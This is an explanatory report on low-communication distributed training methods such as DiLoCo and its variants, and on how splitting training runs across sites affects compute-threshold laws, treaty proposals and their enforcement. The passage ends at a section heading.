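# Low-communication distributed training and limits on AI training compute

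## Training compute, compute limits and what it means to split a run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so several governments have written FLOP thresholds into their laws on advanced AI. For most of the field's history, developers did each large training run in one data center. Newer methods, known together as low-communication training, let distant data centers train a single model while rarely exchanging data. A developer can therefore split a run across different buildings, or across computers rented from different companies. The effect of splitting a run on a compute limit depends on what the limit measures.

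### What happens in a training step

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. Training improves the parameters in many small steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and compute the loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the real next tokens. They then work backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. Finally, they move every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The new parameters are θ − ηg, where θ is the old parameters, g is the gradient and η is the step size. Real runs use more elaborate versions of this update, but they all need the gradient.

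One copy of a large model would take far too long to get through the training text, so developers train several copies at once, a method called data parallelism. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes how each copy trains on its own share of the data and then synchronizes with the others. Each copy is called a replica, and a replica of a large model may fill many chips. In the ordinary form of the method, the replicas average their gradients at every step and all apply that average, so they stay identical. If the shares are equal, the average equals the gradient that one machine would have computed for the whole batch.

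This requires a lot of traffic, because the gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a model of 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per entry, the gradient is 140 gigabytes, and each replica has to exchange at least that much at every step. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, the transfer would take about 19 minutes. The step's arithmetic might take a few seconds, and the chips would sit idle for the rest of the time. Inside one data center, specialized networking equipment shortens the wait to a tolerable length, which is the main technical reason developers have kept their chips together. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo reduce the amount of data exchanged, by up to a factor of 500 according to Kryś and colleagues.

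Keeping the chips together has also made them easy to find. By 2025 the largest training runs drew well over 100 megawatts, roughly the demand of 80,000 households, and only a few companies could build or rent a site that large. Much of the case for regulating AI through compute depends on the chips being easy to find and on so few companies being able to train at this scale.

### Two ways to count training compute

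FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has traveled. There are two standard ways to estimate this amount.

One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as many, adding another four.

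The other starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data.

By the first formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 208 billion tokens of text takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2.08 × 10^11), or about 10^22 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so 16 of them at 50 percent utilization perform about 1.58 × 10^16. At that speed, the run would take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same hardware figures and calls 50 percent utilization realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes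 half as fast, the run would take about two weeks.

The two formulas should agree, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, lists comparing their results as one possible check on what a developer declares. The developer can use both formulas because it knows the parameters, the tokens and the chips. A cloud provider knows only how many of its own chips the customer used and for how long. It can use the second formula without looking at the customer's code or data, but the result covers only the work done on that provider's machines.

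Splitting a training run across sites divides the compute among them but leaves the total unchanged. If ten sites each hold a replica of the model and each trains on a tenth of the tokens, each site performs a tenth of the operations.

There is less agreement on which computation to include in the total. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large, varied body of text. The EU also counts activities such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, if they are meant to make the model more capable before release.

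### Limits on the model

The EU AI Act applies its compute threshold to the model. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" when the "cumulative amount of computation used for training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025.

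California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a threshold ten times higher, covering developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, uses the same threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft could override three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

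A second federal proposal, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), specifies how to count training compute. It adds the compute of the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. Its main publication and audit duties fall on developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Both sums include affiliates, so a developer could not avoid these duties by dividing its budget among sister companies. The responsible official could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. This is an odd choice, because *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists the bill as pending in committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared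 Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven other or overlapping AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

### Limits on the cluster

A cluster is a group of chips that a fast network joins into one machine. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and on any cluster in a single data center with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

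Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that goes much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, and they want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress toward it. Their draft limits both training runs and hardware. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.

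The draft calls any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents a "covered chip cluster" and would require it to be housed in a declared and monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, which the draft defines as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Each government would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters, listing the chips' location, type, quantity, interconnections and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days.

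The cluster rule supports the training ban by limiting how fast an owner can train, which limits how much compute a run can use in a practical amount of time. Sixteen H100s that need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP need two years to reach 10^24. An owner who stays under the cluster line could break the ban in theory, but Scher and colleagues call this "somewhat impractical". That reasoning holds for one group of 16 chips, but forty such groups would need less than three weeks if they could train one model together without losing efficiency.

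The table shows how many H100s would reach each threshold in 90 days at the speed used in the worked example.

| Training compute | Where the threshold appears | What follows above it | H100s running for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | 1 to 2 |
| 10^23 FLOP | The same draft | Ban on further training of existing models | 13 |
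| 10^24 FLOP | The same draft | Ban on all training runs | 130 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Notification, evaluation, risk and security duties | 1,300 |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53, RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act bill | Safety and transparency duties | 13,000 |

A developer who wants to split a run of 10^24 FLOP has to find sites for 130 chips, while a run of 10^26 FLOP requires sites for 13,000.

### Limits on what one provider supplies

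A limit can also apply to the sale of compute. A per-provider cap would restrict how much training compute one cloud company may supply to one customer, or how much it may supply without telling the government.

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a reporting requirement in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Banks must verify who their customers are, and providers of AI compute would have a similar duty once a customer's use approached a FLOP threshold. The provider would establish who owns the customer, keep records, and report any customer that fits a high-risk profile set by the government. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they already have the usage figures they would need. Egan and Heim suggested a starting threshold at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. This would have affected only a handful of customers at the time.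 Providers would also keep a running total of each customer's use, since a customer may buy compute in installments.

No cap of this kind appears to be in force in late 2026, and none of the main bills on cloud access before Congress contains a figure for one. US export rules restrict shipping advanced chips, but Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that they do not generally restrict renting the same chips over the internet. The Commerce Department's export bureau has held in advisory opinions since 2009 that its powers do not extend to cloud services, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, cites a $1.2 billion deal of December 2025 that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips at a Japanese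 provider. A B200 is faster than an H100, so by the table above, those chips could take a training run past 10^26 FLOP in under 90 days.

The Remote Access Security Act, the bill that had gone furthest by July, had passed the House and was waiting for a Senate vote. It would let the export bureau control remote access by foreign persons, but leaves the bureau to decide which chips, which countries and what kind of control. The bureau's later regulations could specify an amount of compute. Tan suggests something similar, audits once a renter passes a compute threshold. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would only allow providers to report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). A January 2026 chip-export rule in the Federal Register requires some chip buyers to screen who their remote users are, but doesn't limit how much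 those users compute. The newest measure is an interim final rule from the Commerce Department, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) covered in November. A firm answer on caps would require checking that rule's terms.

### Owing a duty and being detected

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and divides the work evenly among ten cloud providers, so that each supplies 2 × 10^25. Under the California law the developer has still trained a frontier model, however many providers it used. The EU also counts compute cumulatively, so splitting the run makes no difference there either. Erben and colleagues recommend including all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the released model, and in a split run every site's work contributes to the same set of parameters. A developer who stayed silent would be breaking the law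 rather than exploiting a gap in it. Splitting may even leave the developer slightly worse off, because a split run that wastes some compute needs more in total to produce an equally good model and so crosses the threshold sooner.

Splitting a run makes it harder for others to detect. A single provider hosting the whole run could work out from its billing records that a customer had passed 10^26. If ten providers each host a tenth of the run, each sees a large job, but none can work out the total without help from the other nine. Smaller data centers are also harder for inspectors to find. Scher and colleagues judge that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

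When a limit applies to a cluster or a provider, splitting a run can mean that the duty no longer applies. For example, the cluster clause of Executive Order 14110 covered only machines in a single data center, with a combined peak speed threshold of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. Two data centers with 60,000 H100s each would have exceeded that threshold together, but neither would have met the definition. The order's separate threshold for models would still have applied to whatever the developer trained there. A per-provider cap has the same weakness if nobody adds up a customer's purchases across providers.

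Careful drafting can close this kind of gap. The treaty draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. It also forbids governments from breaking up a cluster to escape the rule. Under this definition, forty groups of 16 chips that train one model are a single undeclared cluster, and their training run counts in full toward the ban. But someone still has to discover that the groups are working together. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 chips partly because lower limits are harder to enforce, though they accept that it may have to fall to 8.

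The loss of visibility matters most when a developer is willing to break the law. A large AI company with investors, auditors and thousands of employees would struggle to keep a run of 10^26 FLOP secret however many sites it used, and a threshold that relies on the company's own report works tolerably well. A developer willing to break the law will not report its run, so regulators must rely mostly on the provider's records and on inspections, both of which are less effective when the run is split.

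### Compute structuring

Banking regulators faced this problem decades ago. US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in one day. Some customers avoided this by splitting their money across several accounts or days to keep each transaction below the threshold, a practice known as structuring. According to Egan and Heim, regulators barely enforced the reporting rule for more than a decade, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, both reports and evasion by customers rose sharply. Congress eventually made structuring itself a crime, even when the money came from a legal source.

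In compute structuring, a developer does the same with a computing job, dividing or altering it so that no part triggers a threshold. Kryś and colleagues describe one form of this, in which a developer splits a run into smaller workloads that run in parallel at different cloud providers. Data parallelism makes this possible, and low-communication training makes it far more practical because the providers' data centers no longer need an extremely fast link between them. Kryś and colleagues do not claim to know whether many developers would try it.

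The analogy is useful but imperfect in two ways. Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000, but ten separate sites usually train a somewhat worse model than one site with the same chips, or need more compute to train an equal one. The size of that penalty largely determines how attractive structuring is. The law also differs. In banking, the bank must file the report, and a depositor who keeps each transaction small has no separate duty to declare the total. Under the EU and California thresholds, the duty falls on the developer from the start, so structuring only hides an existing breach. Structuring truly avoids a rule only when that rule applies just to the compute provider or to a single building.

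### Multi-site and decentralized training

Most developers who split a training run are not trying to stay under a compute threshold. Kryś and colleagues separate two practices that policy debates often confuse. One is multi-site training, which they call "distributed", where one organization coordinates a run across several distant data centers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 are examples, although neither company has published the distances involved. Developers train this way to get enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest runs will draw 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, and that much power is easier to find in several places than in one.

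In decentralized training, many independent owners contribute computers, and the goal is a run with no central coordinator. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research lead this work and say they want to offer an alternative to the large companies. By mid-2025 they had trained models of around 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. They are working toward designs in which a newcomer could join without anyone's approval, other participants would check its work cryptographically, and the run would continue if some machines dropped out. No project had reached full decentralization when Kryś and colleagues wrote.

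Multi-site and decentralized training share technical methods but pose different problems for a regulator. In multi-site training, one organization knows the total compute, signs the contracts and can be fined. This includes a developer that rents from several clouds to stay under a per-provider cap, or that fills several small buildings with its own chips. In decentralized training, there may be nobody in that position. The FRONTIER Act bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The word "initiated" would probably cover a start-up that launches a run on other people's machines, but it is harder to say whom the definition would cover if the participants had organized the run among themselves.

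## How low-communication training works

### The bandwidth problem

A typical home internet connection uploads about 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses that speed to estimate how long ordinary data parallelism would take for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which makes roughly 235,000 steps. With 32 bits per parameter, sending the gradient and receiving the average at each step comes to

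2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 4.3 × 10^13 bits

or about 8 days of transfer at 60 Mbps. Doing this 235,000 times would take more than 5,000 years.

If the participants exchange updates only once every 500 steps and shrink each number from 32 bits to 4, they need 470 exchanges instead of 235,000, and each exchange takes about one day instead of eight. The total exchange time falls by a factor of 500 × 8 = 4,000, to about 490 days.

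This calculation covers only communication time. Computation adds to it unless the chips can keep working during a transfer. The calculation also assumes that every participant can hold all 671 billion parameters, which no home computer can, and that the full 60 Mbps is always available. It further assumes that a model learns as much from 470 coarse exchanges as from 235,000 precise ones, which is not quite true. Data centers, however, have much faster connections than homes. At 1 gigabit per second (Gbps), each exchange would take about an hour and a half and all 470 would take 29 days, a delay that a developer with several data centers could tolerate.

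### The DiLoCo algorithm

The factor of 500 comes from DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed it at Google DeepMind from federated averaging, a technique for training a shared model on many mobile phones without collecting their owners' data. One round of DiLoCo with k sites works as follows:

1. Each site copies the shared parameters θ into its own replica, so θᵢ = θ.
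2. Each site trains its replica on its own share of the data for H inner steps, without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. An outer optimizer updates the shared parameters in one outer step: m ← βm + Δ, then θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm).
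6. The sites copy the new θ and start the next round.

The sites communicate only once every H steps, when they average their changes and share the result. The average Δ has one entry per parameter, like a gradient, and researchers call it the outer gradient. Δ is the old parameters minus the new ones, so subtracting it from θ moves the shared model toward the replicas.

The quantity m is momentum, a running total of past outer gradients in which older ones gradually fade. The number β sets how slowly they fade, and α is the size of the outer step. Douillard and colleagues used β = 0.9 and α = 0.7.

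Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and after H inner steps one site has moved it to 0.90 and another to 0.80, an average decrease of 0.15. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.85. In DiLoCo's first round, the momentum term m is 0.15, and the parameter falls by 0.7 × (0.15 + 0.9 × 0.15), or about 0.20, to 0.80. If the average decrease is 0.15 again in the next round, m grows to 0.285 and the parameter falls by about 0.28. Momentum thus speeds up movement in a consistent direction, while changes that reverse from round to round largely cancel.

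Setting β = 0 and α = 1 turns the outer step into plain averaging, which performed poorly in the 2023 tests. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a 512-million-parameter model with and without outer momentum and got losses of 2.76 and 2.87, respectively. Synchronizing at every step gave a loss of 2.69, so removing the momentum more than doubled the gap with that baseline.

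### The experiments of 2023

The original tests used small models, with 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main test, Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on web text in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. They then copied it to eight replicas, which trained for another 64,000 steps in 128 rounds of 500 steps. They measured quality by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 15 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely next tokens.

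| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Compute | Time | Exchanges between replicas | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | None | 16.23 |
| Eight replicas, synchronized at every step | 8× | 1× | 64,000 | 15.30 |
| Eight replicas with DiLoCo | 8× | 1× | 128 | 15.02 |
| One replica, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | None | 14.72 |

With the same compute and 500 times fewer exchanges, DiLoCo did slightly better than eight replicas that synchronized at every step, and this result made the method well known. But one replica that did the same amount of arithmetic in sequence (last row of the table) produced a better model, though it took eight times as long. Douillard and colleagues attribute this to the outer step, which in effect uses too large a batch. DiLoCo therefore saves time and communication but uses compute and data less efficiently than a long run on one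 machine.

The method worked nearly as well when the replicas communicated less. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9 percent. In another test, each replica had a 50 percent chance of failing to send its update in any round, which raised perplexity by 2.1 percent. The replicas could also train on different kinds of text without much harm to the final model.

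Douillard and colleagues also varied the number of replicas during training, increasing it from one to eight in some runs and reducing it from eight to one in others. The final quality depended on the total compute and hardly at all on when that compute was available. A developer could therefore use machines that are available only part of the time, such as cheap rented servers that the provider may reclaim at any moment. However, adding more than eight replicas brought little further improvement, and the leading language models of the time were about a thousand times larger than those tested.

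### Synchronizing while training continues

DiLoCo reduces the total data that the sites exchange, but not the peak traffic. After hundreds of steps with no traffic, every site has to send a full-size update at once, and its chips wait until the average comes back. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), Douillard, Donchev and colleagues changed both the size and the timing of these transfers.

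One method divides a language model's stack of layers into fragments of three layers each, and the sites synchronize one fragment at a time. With two fragments and H = 100 inner steps between exchanges, for example, the sites would synchronize one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment keeps the same interval between exchanges, but in a 24-layer model each transfer is one-eighth the size of a full-model transfer.

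The chips also keep training during the transfer. A site sends its changes to a fragment, continues for a few steps, and then blends the result into its current copy:

new fragment = w × local version + (1 − w) × synchronized version

With w = 0.5, the two versions count equally. With w = 0, the site discards the updates it made to the fragment during the transfer. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent. The researchers recommend a delay of at most 5 steps, because a longer one hardly reduces waiting further.

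Overlap is less safe on its own. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a test of a five-step overlap without the fragments, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training diverged (became unstable and failed) after about 900 steps under one group of settings and after about 500 under the settings recommended for Streaming DiLoCo. Synchronizing a few layers at a time apparently limits the damage from late updates.

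With both changes and 4-bit updates, Douillard and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, using two replicas that synchronized each fragment every 100 steps. Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 terabytes over such a run, compared with 4,418 for ordinary data parallelism, and both reached a final loss of 2.45. They estimate that over a 1 Gbps link, training would take 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo and 1,097 hours with ordinary data parallelism, compared with 6.75 hours on an infinitely fast network. The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from only two replicas, and one can infer little about how twenty would behave from two that stay close to each other.

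Larger models do not necessarily need faster links. In the researchers' simulations, Streaming DiLoCo kept the chips busy 95 percent of the time with links of 1 to 5 Gbps, whether the model had 1 billion or 100 billion parameters. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100 Gbps for the smaller model and 300 Gbps for the larger. A bigger model has bigger updates, but each training step also takes longer, which leaves more time to send them.

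DiLoCo needs more memory. Ordinary training with AdamW stores three numbers for each parameter: its value and two running averages that the optimizer uses. DiLoCo adds two more, the shared value θ and the momentum m, which increases the total by two-thirds. Because Streaming DiLoCo works on one fragment at a time, it can keep most of the extra numbers in the computer's main memory rather than on the chips. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the researchers calculate that the chips would then need only 2 percent more memory.

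### Making the updates smaller

Sites can reduce traffic by exchanging updates less often or by sending less data in each exchange. The simplest form of compression is quantization, which rounds each number to fit into fewer bits. Streaming DiLoCo uses one bit for the sign of each change and three for its approximate size as a power of two. Each site then adds up the received values at full 32-bit precision to keep rounding errors from accumulating.

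Four bits appear close to the lower limit for this simple approach. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) compared several levels of precision on a two-billion-parameter model. Relative to 16-bit updates, 4-bit updates raised the loss by 0.09 percent, 2-bit updates by 32 percent and 1-bit updates by 83 percent.

Sparsification goes further by leaving out most of the numbers. In the top-k version, a site sends only the k largest entries of its update. Discarding the rest harms training, as the Streaming DiLoCo researchers found when they tried it. Error feedback solves much of this problem by saving the unsent part for later. Each site keeps a buffer e, which starts at zero, and in each round it calculates

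e ← βe + Δᵢ

sᵢ = the k largest entries of e, after rounding

e ← e − sᵢ

It sends only sᵢ. If a parameter's change is too small to send in one round, it stays in the buffer and adds to later changes in the same direction until the total is large enough to send.

*DeMo* (2024), by Peng and Quesnelle of Nous Research and colleagues, applied this idea to training that still synchronizes at every step. Each replica keeps its own momentum, which also stores the changes it hasn't yet sent. The replica divides this momentum into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and applies a cosine transform, which JPEG image compression also uses. The transform concentrates most of the information in a few coefficients, and the replica sends only those.

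For a 300-million-parameter model, sending 8 of the 4,096 coefficients in each block cut the data per step from 637 megabytes to 7.5, a factor of 85. The model scored at least as well as a conventionally trained one on three standard benchmarks. But the replicas still have to communicate at every step, so a long-distance connection can delay training even when the messages are tiny.

Sarfi and colleagues' method, SparseLoCo, combines sparsification with DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges. Simply adding top-k selection to DiLoCo gave poor results. But the error-feedback buffer accumulates past changes in much the same way as outer momentum, so they removed the momentum and used the buffer for both purposes. This also let them round the selected values to 2 bits. The table shows their comparison on a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas and 10 billion tokens. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo synchronized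 every 15 steps. The total is the size of one update multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Share of entries sent | Size of one update | Exchanges | Total per replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
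| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo sent about 3 percent of the entries in each update and came within 0.01 of the loss of ordinary training while communicating roughly 900 times less data. Rounding the values further would not shrink the updates much, because a replica also has to send the position of each selected entry, and at this setting the positions take up about three-quarters of the message.

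DeMo does noticeably worse in this comparison than in its own developers' tests, which found no loss of quality. The models, data and tuning differed, and each team was evaluating its own method, so the ranking is less certain than the table suggests. Most of these comparisons also used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Epoch AI notes that developers have not yet tried many of the techniques together or at large scale, and expects some of them to fail. It still concludes that enough will work to keep bandwidth from limiting decentralized training any time soon.

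### Letting sites run at their own speed

DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo require the sites to stay synchronized, so if one site fails or falls behind, the others eventually have to wait for it. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind and Google Research published in April 2026, removes this requirement.

It divides the chips into groups called learners, and each learner trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. A central program called the syncer keeps the shared parameters and runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. After every step, each learner reports how many steps and tokens it has completed. The syncer then collects one fragment of the model from the learners that have reported, combines their changes, takes an outer step and sends the new fragment back. The main experiments used 24 fragments and the syncer handled one per step, so it updated each fragment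 every 24 steps.

The syncer needs reports from only a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, which was usually one. It then waits briefly so that slightly slower learners can take part. A learner that has processed more tokens since the last exchange has more influence on the result. If a learner fails, the syncer leaves it out. When the learner returns after a long absence, it copies recent parameters from a working learner and catches up on the updates it missed.

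Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that different learners' changes to the model's weights point in almost unrelated directions, so the average of M changes is about √M times shorter than any one of them. They therefore average the lengths and directions separately. With 16 learners, this raised a two-billion-parameter model's average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5.

The grace period mattered when the hardware was mixed. The team trained a model on eight learners that used two generations of Google's TPU chips, the slowest of which ran 18 percent behind the fastest, and added random variation in speed. When the syncer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace period, this rose to 100 percent, but the average score on vision benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace period raised the score to 37.0 and kept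 the chips fully busy.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, reports that it needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary data parallelism. Under frequent hardware failures, Decoupled DiLoCo kept 88 percent of the computing capacity doing useful work, while ordinary data parallelism kept 27 percent. These figures match the technical paper, but they come from simulations and depend heavily on the baseline.

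The bandwidth figures assume a five-billion-parameter model spread over eight data centers, with one second of computation per step and chips that spend 95 percent of their time computing. The 0.84 Gbps figure also assumes 4-bit updates. With 16-bit updates, training needs 3.3 Gbps, which is 60 times less than ordinary data parallelism, compared with 236 times less for 4-bit updates. If each step takes five seconds, as it might for a larger model, the figures drop to 0.17 Gbps with 4-bit updates and 40 Gbps for the ordinary method. The exact ratio means little without its conditions, but the reduction is large under all of them.

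Eight links of 0.84 Gbps add up to less than 7 Gbps, well below the 25 Gbps limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. This setup would be covered only by the draft's broader wording about chips that work together, which inspectors cannot check by looking at a cable's capacity.

The 88 percent figure comes from a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so one fails every 26 seconds. The team chose the failure rate arbitrarily and had only about a thousand real chips. The 27 percent baseline is a system that stops whenever a chip fails. An "elastic" system, which drops the affected group of chips and continues after a short pause, reached 58 percent. This is the fairer comparison, and the paper uses it in its conclusion.

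In these tests, a five-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with simulated failures performed about as well as the elastic system's model. It averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 69.7 for the elastic system, and 58.6 on vision benchmarks, compared with 59.4.

A developer with a few thousand chips at small sites would see failures less often than every 26 seconds, so it would benefit more from being able to use unequal sites and to add or remove them during the run. In one experiment, the team began with four learners and added twelve more for part of the training, as if spare chips had become available at night. The run finished in 62 percent of the original time. Ordinary data parallelism with the same extra chips needed 80 percent, because each new replica had to receive the full model before training could continue. Outside simulations, the team has also used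 the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbps.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

After training a model on a large body of text, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the model tries each problem several times, and training makes attempts that score above the average for that problem more likely and those below it less likely.

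Generating the attempts is much of the work, and it is easy to distribute. Each machine needs the current parameters and a list of problems, and it sends back mostly text. It does not compute gradients, so it needs much less memory than a machine that trains the model, and it does not need to communicate with other machines generating attempts.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the start-up Prime Intellect, which further trained QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. Volunteers around the world generated the model's attempts at these problems on their own machines, more than 800 in total according to Epoch AI. A central cluster trusted by the company did all the parameter updates.

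In each round, the central cluster sent the new parameters to the volunteers through a network of relay servers. The 62-gigabyte file took 14 minutes on average to reach everyone, at about 590 Mbps. The volunteers' machines then wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems, giving the cluster 4,096 answers to learn from.

The volunteers generated answers with parameters that were two rounds old, a method called asynchronous reinforcement learning. Waiting for answers from the newest version of the model would have left the cluster's chips idle during every transfer. Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues tried delays of up to four rounds on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it improved as quickly as it did with no delay. A slightly outdated model can still produce correct answers, and the current model can still learn from them. With short answers, the cluster needed about 22 minutes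 for each round of updates, and enough new answers were ready about 22 minutes after each broadcast, so it rarely had to wait.

Because anyone could join, the company had to guard against volunteers who might cheat to save money by running a smaller model or cutting answers short. Each machine had to submit a compact fingerprint of its internal calculations along with its answers. Trusted computers recalculated a random sample and compared the results. This check can be up to 100 times faster than writing the answers, because a model can read a finished text all at once but has to write one token at a time. Machines that failed the check lost their place in the run.

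The model improved only slightly. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and its score on a programming benchmark rose from 66.1 to 67.8. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room to improve. The experiment is better evidence that the logistics work than that volunteers can produce a much stronger model.

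The division of labor is more relevant to compute limits. Generating attempts used about 4.5 times as much compute as updating the parameters, so the central cluster did less than a fifth of the arithmetic. The ratio was high partly because the company discarded any problem on which all 16 attempts succeeded or all failed, and had the volunteers generate more. Those problems gave it nothing to compare. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the volunteers' share to grow as models take on harder problems and succeed less often.

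A threshold that counted only the compute spent on parameter updates would miss more than four-fifths of the compute in such a run. The EU's broader count would probably also include the compute spent generating attempts. A cloud provider would still find this work difficult to recognize, because a machine generating attempts is doing the same kind of work as one answering ordinary users' questions.

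## What limits the number and size of the pieces

A developer who splits a pretraining run across sites has to decide how many sites to use and how large a model to train. Replicas that train separately waste some of their compute, and the waste grows with the number of replicas. Each site also needs enough memory for a whole replica, so small sites can only train small models.

### Why replicas that drift apart waste compute

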